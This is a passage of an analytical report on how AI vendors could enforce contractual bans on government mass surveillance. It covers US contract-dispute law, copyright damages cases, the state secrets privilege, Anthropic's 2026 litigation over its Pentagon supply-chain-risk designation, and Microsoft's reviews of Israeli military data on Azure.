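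The draft would also have made it hard for a vendor to act on any surveillance it discovered. It treated prompts, answers and logs as government data, and let the vendor's staff read them only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. It also barred vendors from using the data in business decisions. If an employee fixing a fault came across surveillance of Americans, the vendor arguably could not have used that discovery to decide whether to keep selling to the agency.

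After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose and limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. This restriction could be useful, because an agency that bought a model to answer questions about benefits would need a new or broader contract before using it to search for protesters. But the agency writes the scope of work, and a phrase like "investigative support" could cover many uses.

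GSA issued the clause in late September, and it took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", a policy that applies at once and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Will's account of the changes since June mentions no change to the license. The final version lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.

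The clause also overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor that wants to keep a ban on surveillance should therefore negotiate it into the contract's scope of work rather than rely on its usual usage policy. This matters particularly to Anthropic because it still has a large potential market among civilian agencies. Wilkinson (2026) reported on October 27, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, that GSA had expanded its agreement with the company to give federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase.

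## What a vendor can do in law when the government breaks a term

If a federal agency breaks a clear ban on surveillance in its contract with a vendor, the vendor usually can't ask a judge to order the agency to stop, although it could if the customer were private. The vendor's other options depend heavily on the kind of contract it signed.

### Standard contracts and other transaction agreements

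Disputes under a standard federal contract follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The vendor first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and must certify any claim above $100,000 as accurate and made in good faith. The officer then has 60 days to decide a claim of that size or name a date for the decision. If the officer denies the claim, the vendor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or a year to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. Agency reviews can add to the delay. At the Air Force, *Subpart 5333.2* of the procurement rules requires the officer to get legal advice before issuing a decision, and to request a specialist review if the dispute concerns intellectual property.

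The standard disputes clause requires the vendor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is over (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The basic version applies only to claims that another part of the contract could resolve, so a vendor might argue that it can stop work after a serious breach of a surveillance ban. But an agency that considers uninterrupted work vital to national security can use an alternate version that requires the vendor to continue even then, and a Pentagon vendor will probably encounter that version.

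The vendor must also put a figure on any claim for damages. In March 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract claims against the government, ruled against HealtheState, a company that accused the government of misusing its software to support Army veterinarians. According to Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026), the contract claim failed because the company had not clearly stated the claim's basis and amount. A vendor that can't see how often an agency ran its model would also have difficulty stating an amount.

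The act also lets a vendor ask the officer, and then the court, to interpret a contract term without claiming any money, which may be worth more to the vendor than damages. A judge could declare, for example, that "deliberate tracking" includes tracing every phone at a rally. Judges can decline such a request if they think damages would be enough, and a declaration doesn't order anyone to stop. But an agency that carried on after losing would struggle to claim that it had honestly misunderstood the term.

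Other transaction agreements fall outside the act. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) warns officials that there is "no statutory process" for settling disagreements under these agreements. It suggests that they negotiate one, with deadlines for raising and answering complaints and a way to take a dispute to more senior people before anyone sues. The parties also negotiate whether the government can change the terms by itself and when each side can terminate. The guide says a vendor might want a right to terminate if, for example, the technology has less commercial value than expected or the government is too slow to act. It doesn't list misuse by the government as an example, but a vendor can still ask for a right to terminate on that ground.

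A vendor that negotiated no dispute procedure can probably still sue. Castellano (2019), in *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts*, argues that these agreements are contracts with the government. If so, they come under the Tucker Act, which lets vendors sue the United States for money when it breaks a contract. The Public Contracting Institute also concludes in its training slides that the Court of Federal Claims should be able to hear these disputes, but that the boards of contract appeals probably cannot.

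An agreement that doesn't mention the standard duty to keep working could help the vendor. That duty applies only if the parties wrote it in, and ordinary contract law lets one side stop performing after a serious breach by the other. But if the vendor stops and a court later disagrees with its reading of the contract, the vendor is in breach.

OpenAI is probably in this position. The documents obtained by The Intercept indicate that its classified deal updated its 2025 prototype agreement. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, lists the 2025 agreement as an other transaction agreement. OpenAI would therefore have mainly the remedies it negotiated, which it has not published.

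### When an integrator holds the contract

A vendor that supplies its model through an integrator may have no contract with the agency. Avue Technologies, which sold software to a federal agency through a reseller, accused the agency of breaking the software license, but the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals held that Avue could not bring the claim itself. *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software Through GSA Reseller…*, by the law firm Wiley, called the ruling the first reported decision of its kind. The Federal Circuit set the ruling aside in 2024 because the board had dismissed the case for the wrong reason, but it did not decide whether Avue had an enforceable contract with the government.

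Wiley describes a workaround in which the company that holds the government contract, such as an integrator like Palantir, submits a "pass through" claim on the vendor's behalf. This can work only if the government broke a promise it made to the integrator and the integrator is willing to accuse its own customer. If the integrator's contract allowed any lawful use, there would be no broken promise.

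The vendor could still sue the integrator for breaking their private agreement. An ordinary court can order a private company to stop supplying a model, so this may be the vendor's best chance of an injunction. The suit would succeed only if the agreement made the integrator responsible for what its government users did, or required it to end their access.

### Why the remedy is usually money

A vendor can sue the United States only if Congress has consented, and for broken contracts Congress has mostly consented to claims for money, under the Tucker Act. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal district courts order agencies to stop acting unlawfully, but judges have long refused to use it to enforce contracts, because that would get around the Tucker Act's limits. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a dispute over canceled teacher-training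 grants. A vendor can seek an injunction if its case rests on a statute or the Constitution instead of the contract, as Anthropic did when it challenged its supply-chain risk designation.

Copyright law doesn't let a vendor stop the government from using its work. When the government infringes a copyright, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code limits the owner to a suit for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The same limit applies when a contractor infringes with the government's authorization or consent. The Federal Circuit has called the result "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license", because the government can keep using the work and pay for it afterward.

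The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) shows how small that payment can be. Bitmanagement's software let the Navy view its bases in 3D. The Navy bought 100 single-computer licenses in 2008 and later switched to a license that allowed unlimited installation as long as a tracking program, Flexera, capped the number of simultaneous users. Starting in 2013, the Navy made the software available on more than 429,000 computers, but Flexera did not enforce the cap. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

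The Navy won the first trial. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that using Flexera was a condition of the license, so the Navy had infringed the copyright by copying the software without a working cap. Bitmanagement wanted $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court instead awarded $154,400, or about 36 cents per copy. It based the award on the license it estimated the two sides would have negotiated in 2013 for the Navy's actual use, with 597 individual licenses at $200 each and 100 shared ones at $350 each. The Federal Circuit upheld the award on January 7, 2025. By then the case had lasted more than eight years, according to *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga* (Wilson, 2025).

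The Navy produced no usage logs for the first year of the infringement and had not tracked use of the software outside one of its platforms. For the missing year, the court used the highest yearly figure it had. Bitmanagement hurt its own case by insisting on payment per copy and never offering its own estimate of how much the Navy had used the software.

The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) is a closer parallel to a classified deployment. In September 2013, 4DD licensed a program for combining military health records. The program could detect unauthorized copying, but turning on that feature would have created a security risk on the government's networks, so the government was responsible for monitoring its own compliance. 4DD learned of unlicensed copies the next year and asked to be paid for 68 extra processor cores. After a limited investigation, the two sides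 settled on 168 cores, for about $1.7 million.

During those talks, a government official ordered every copy at a test center deleted, and the settlement did not count those copies. 4DD sued in August 2015, seeking more than $5 billion. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores. It awarded 4DD about $12.7 million and separately ordered the government to pay roughly $1.1 million for destroying evidence, whether intentionally or negligently.

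The Federal Circuit vacated part of the award in July 2026. One of its reasons, which favors 4DD, was that the trial court should not have lowered the price to account for the government's later cancellation of the project, which nobody could have foreseen in 2013. Another, which favors the government, was that courts cannot increase damages against it to punish willful infringement. 4DD then asked the court to reconsider (Mealey's, *Software Makers*, 2026), and eleven years after suing it still had no final award.

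An AI vendor might not get even this far under copyright law. Both companies could show that the government had made extra copies of their software, but an agency that runs a licensed model on forbidden data may make none. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the agency may have no copy at all. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over automated players in an online game, another federal appeals court held that breaking a license condition is infringement only if the condition concerns a right that copyright protects, such as copying. A ban on surveillance would probably fail that test, leaving the vendor with a contract claim.

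Contract damages would also be hard to calculate. Courts try to put the vendor in the position it would have been in if the agency had kept its promise, but a vendor on a fixed fee earns the same whether the agency uses its AI to summarize manuals or to profile protesters. The fee may also be small. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 fixed-amount agreement as worth $200 million, but HigherGov lists it at up to $1,999,999. At that value, even a full refund would cost the Pentagon less than $2 million.

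A court could instead ask what the vendor would have charged for permission, as the trial court did in *Bitmanagement*. A vendor that would have refused at any price cannot name a figure, and the government could argue that a competitor sells an unrestricted model at a similar price. In *4DD*, the trial court found that a cheaper program with some of the same functions weakened the company's bargaining position, and the Federal Circuit accepted that reasoning. The vendor might lose more from customers and employees leaving when they learn of the surveillance, but these losses are difficult to prove, and courts seldom award damages for them in contract cases. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but courts will enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty.

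### When the evidence is secret

In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sought payment for spying that Lloyd said he had done for President Lincoln. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a lawsuit would expose a contract that both sides had agreed to keep secret. It applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to two former spies who said the CIA had promised to support them for life. This rule probably wouldn't block a suit over an AI deal the Pentagon has announced, but it could block one over a deployment whose existence is secret.

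The state secrets privilege is a broader obstacle. If disclosing evidence would endanger national security, the head of the department responsible for that evidence can ask a court to exclude it. If the court agrees, neither side can use it, even if all the lawyers have security clearances.

A contract dispute that depends on such evidence can end with neither side collecting what it claims, as *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) did. In 1991 the Navy canceled a $4.8 billion contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft because the contractors had fallen behind. General Dynamics and its partner McDonnell Douglas replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The government invoked the privilege, so no court could determine whether they were right. The Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began,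 so the government could not recover the $1.35 billion it wanted back and the contractors could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed.

In a dispute over surveillance, the same approach would favor whoever controlled the model. An agency with a copy on its own servers could keep using it. If the vendor ran the model and had already cut off access, the agency would get no damages for the interruption. The ruling doesn't cover every case that involves secrets, and a court might still hear a claim that the vendor could prove without them. But the best evidence of forbidden surveillance would usually be logs showing whom the agency was watching, and the government would be especially likely to withhold those.

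The people under surveillance can rarely sue either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, but the Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception of their messages was "certainly impending". People whose location data an agency buys are even less likely to find out about it, since no surveillance statute requires the agency to tell them. The vendor's contract probably wouldn't help them, because courts seldom let outsiders enforce a government contract, even outsiders who benefit from it.

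### Ending the contract and the government's response

Instead of suing, a vendor could try to withdraw its model, but a standard contract lets only the government terminate for its own convenience. Under a clause that GSA adopted in 2018 for commercial software, a company that thinks an agency has broken its license may not suspend the agency's rights on its own and must keep performing while it pursues a claim.

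An other transaction agreement can give the vendor a right to terminate, but the Pentagon would be reluctant to accept that term after the June 2026 memorandum.

Termination also withdraws the technology from everyone, as Tillipman points out. To stop one analyst, a vendor might have to cut off translators and supply planners who had done nothing wrong. A right to suspend one office's access during a dispute would do less damage, so the vendor would be more willing to use it.

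The government may also be able to keep using a model after the vendor withdraws permission. If the agency has a copy, it can keep running the model, and the vendor could seek only money in a copyright claim. If the agency depends on the vendor's servers, the president could turn to the Defense Production Act to keep access. Tillipman cites reporting that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Anthropic's Claude until it had a replacement, and officials may have had this Act in mind.

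The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other work. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

It is less clear that the act could force a vendor to supply a model without its usual limits. Commerce Department regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. A vendor could argue that its published usage policy is one of those terms and that it has never sold a model without safeguards. The government could answer that the terms-of-sale exception is about matters like price and delivery, and that the act separately lets the president allocate "materials, services, and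 facilities". The government would have a better case for keeping an existing model running than for making the vendor's engineers retrain it, because retraining would look more like an order for a new product.

### One breach by two routes

Suppose a vendor's contract bans using its model on purchased location data about Americans. In January 2027 a government analyst starts using the model on such data every day. In April one of the vendor's engineers sees the files while fixing a fault. The table shows how the dispute would proceed under a standard contract and under an "other transaction" agreement with no terms on disputes. It assumes each lawsuit moves at the pace of *Bitmanagement*, which took about three years to reach a first ruling and eight and a half to reach a final award.

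| Date | Standard contract | Other transaction agreement |
|--|--|--|
| January 2027 | Forbidden use begins | Forbidden use begins |
| April 2027 | Vendor learns of it | Vendor learns of it |
| May 2027 | Vendor sends the contracting officer a certified claim | Vendor complains to the Pentagon, which has no deadline for answering |
| July 2027 | Officer promises a decision by October | Vendor sues in the Court of Federal Claims |
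| October 2027 | Officer rejects the claim, the first ruling | Lawsuit continues |
| January 2028 | Vendor sues in the Court of Federal Claims | Lawsuit continues |
| July 2030 | Lawsuit continues | Judge finds a breach, the first ruling |
| January 2031 | Judge finds a breach, the first ruling from outside the agency | Parties argue over damages |
| 2036 | Final award of damages, in July | Final award of damages, in January |

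The vendor with the other transaction agreement reaches a judge sooner because it doesn't have to wait for a contracting officer's decision. The vendor with the standard contract could still get a ruling first if it asks only for an interpretation of the ban, which would not require a trial on damages.

Either route might lead to a tiny award. If the agency paid $2 million a year and forbidden requests made up 2 percent of its use that year, a court that measured damages by usage might award $40,000. The government could object that its fee had already covered those requests.

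Neither lawsuit would make the analyst stop. Under the standard contract, the vendor would normally have to keep supplying the model during the case. Under the other transaction agreement, it could cut off access in April 2027 if it ran the model itself and was willing to risk a claim for breach. A negotiated right to suspend the office's access on ten days' notice would largely remove that risk and could end the analyst's use by early May.

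## What happened when a vendor held to its limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic went to court because the government shut it out of federal work after it refused to give up two limits on its model, Claude. It never accused the Pentagon of breaking a contract. By the end of September 2026, two courts had issued conflicting rulings on the government's response.

### From accepted terms to an ultimatum

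US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's August 27, 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal.) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security problem at the time. While the bans were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 prototype agreement.

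In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for either use. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that Congress had not written existing law for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about US persons than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

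The private talks stayed polite, but by February both sides were also arguing in public. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

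Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with a military contract from using Claude to answer customer emails.

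Most of the paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. By Lin's account, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on March 5 to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days. Although the Pentagon had publicly ended negotiations, they were still under way on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

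### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the danger differently.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|--|--|--|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
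| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice, though the Constitution may | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
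| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court (here, Judge Lin's in California) | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

Neither court supervises the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two lawsuits over a single decision, and it could win one and lose the other.

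### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and on March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She made the block permanent and set aside the Pentagon's action, according to *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026).

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. But the two bans had been in place for two years without anybody calling them a supply-chain risk, and the idea first appeared in the record after the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his order, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his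 memo, Michael held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin thought the emails showed the opposite, since officials seemed ready to sign a deal once they had made a public example of the company.

The February 24 meeting is some evidence against this finding. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term, which suggests that refusal alone might have been enough to trigger it. Lin responded that newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. The evidence of retaliation is stronger for the measures that went well beyond military procurement, because a disagreement over a Pentagon contract hardly explains why the federal housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

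Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. A letter from the company could have corrected the memo's main error, the belief that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government produced no evidence for that belief and stopped defending it in court.

The rest of the record was thin. Michael's memo contained the entire rationale and did not discuss less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees also omitted this discussion, although the statute requires it. Lin held that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and that a company does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

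The victory did not protect the surveillance ban itself. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could still replace Claude with a model whose maker accepted its terms.

### The appeals court's ruling

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the judges also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin had focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic has no access. But when a maker trains a model to refuse certain requests, those refusals are already built in at delivery.

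On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

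This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin also found that the restrictions on Pentagon use were purely contractual, so software did not enforce the surveillance ban. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is true, but the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in that the Pentagon distrusted it.

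The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so the definition should require ill intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". The majority's test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier's motive doesn't matter.

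The text of Section 4713 gives the majority some support. It applies to "any person", while the older law refers to an adversary, and "maliciously" describes only one of the listed acts. But the acts listed around "manipulate" are sabotage, malicious code and data theft, and readers would normally expect a catch-all phrase at the end of such a list to cover similar acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The dictionary definitions fit even a license server that enforces a 100-login limit, because it controls how a product operates so as to decline its use.

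Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a certain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Under that reading, OpenAI would pose a greater risk than Anthropic if it controls its safety stack as it says, because those technical controls would make it better able to enforce a surveillance ban. OpenAI is safe for now because the Pentagon agreed to its terms, but the Pentagon had also agreed to Anthropic's terms.

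The statute still requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. That requirement would protect the maker of an ordinary license server, but it may protect an AI vendor less because the majority gave the Pentagon extra deference on national security.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It found the process fair because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let Anthropic contest it.

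The two courts' readings of "supply-chain risk" can both be correct, because the statutes are worded differently. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin also reviewed the president's and Hegseth's public orders, which contained most of the hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion. But both designations came from the same decision by Hegseth, and Lin thought Michael's memo justifying it was itself direct evidence of retaliation.

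### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Section 4713 requires. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

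The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the conflict with Lin's decision gives the full court another reason to rehear the case.

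The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. Meanwhile, the Section 4713 exclusion bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

### The argument over a veto

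In announcing the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The charge came with insults, but it rests on a serious principle. Voters can remove elected officials who misuse the armed forces, but not a company's executives. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses it disliked, the military's options would depend on the consciences of a few executives, who might change their minds or sell the company to someone with different views. A commander also must know before an operation begins that the software will work. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses once a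 mission depends on its product.

The best evidence for the government comes from a meeting on December 4, 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic was offering to make the ban more flexible, but an officer who needed an exception would have to phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation, which is exactly what the Pentagon objects to.

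Anthropic's main reply is that the government can decline to buy Claude. A supplier that states its limits openly leaves elected officials free to reject them, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon had used Claude under these bans for two years, so its leaders had already made the choice that is theirs under the principle. They were entitled to change their minds, but they could have done so without labeling the company a security risk.

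The government's partial answer is that other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so canceling one contract would not remove it from military systems. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover risky subcontractors. A narrow order to keep Claude out of military products would have been easier to defend than Hegseth's original announcement, and the Justice Department largely retreated to that position in court. Its lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

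The principle also fits the surveillance ban less well than the weapons ban. A commander may need an immediate answer about a target, but surveillance of millions of Americans is rarely a battlefield emergency. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that in February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If the Pentagon and Anthropic had meant the same thing by mass surveillance, the ban would not have prohibited anything the Pentagon wanted to do. They disagreed about who gets to define it, particularly for purchased data.

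### What the refusal cost

Many agencies obeyed the president's order at once. On February 27 GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Within days the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

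Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an interest in a high estimate, and nobody could test the estimate because Lin blocked most of the measures 27 days after the president's post. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

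Anthropic was also unusually well placed to resist. In April it announced a new model, Mythos, and within weeks White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on the model. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA had begun using Mythos while the government defended its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. A vendor with an ordinary product would have had less leverage, and one that got most of its income from the Pentagon might not have survived long enough to win an injunction.

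The case may deter other vendors more than it hurt Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts, had to rebuild products that used Claude, and feared similar treatment. Her ruling alone would reassure vendors, but their lawyers must also consider the D.C. Circuit's decision, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company for refusing a contract term even if the company has no hostile intent.

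The dispute is still an incomplete test of enforcement, because nobody alleged that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic did not have to detect a violation, prove it, or cut off a user, and no judge had to decide what the ban covered. The company suffered for refusing to delete a limit, and accusing an agency of breaking one could provoke a harsher response, though a vendor with proof of a breach would also have a stronger claim to public sympathy.

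The closest Anthropic came to enforcing its limits was when one of its executives asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the overseas one that Katsas mentioned. Lin found that the record didn't show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Michael's memo nevertheless listed the questioning among its reasons for concluding that Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk. This matters for enforcement because a vendor that can't see how an agency uses its model may have no way to learn of forbidden surveillance except by asking.

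## Other companies that tried to police government surveillance customers

Other companies have had government users who appeared to be breaking their surveillance rules, whereas nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking Anthropic's ban. Their cases are better evidence than Anthropic's of how a vendor learns about surveillance and what happens when it steps in, though these vendors mostly ran the service on their own servers.

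### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, won Microsoft's support for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. On Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, with the goal of "a million calls an hour".

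Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) said a review had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

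Those blind spots don't explain why the review missed the archive, much of which was apparently in Microsoft's own data centers in Europe. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, offers a better explanation: "those who knew most told the least". An intelligence source told +972 that Unit 8200 was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what it was storing, but that the executives knew the files were audio and could easily guess the rest. Microsoft says it was unaware of the surveillance. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary kept its suspicions from headquarters.

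The joint investigation, published on August 6, 2025, drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents. The documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands by July. The Guardian's figure of about 200 million hours of audio is a conversion from that storage space, and the documents didn't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

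The second review didn't open the ministry's files either, because Microsoft promises its customers that it won't read their content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers relied on the company's own business records. These included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A cloud company charges for what its customers use, so its accounts can show how many terabytes a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it pays for. Emails can show what the customer asked engineers to build, but none of these records can show whose voice is on a recording.

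The reviewers found evidence that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

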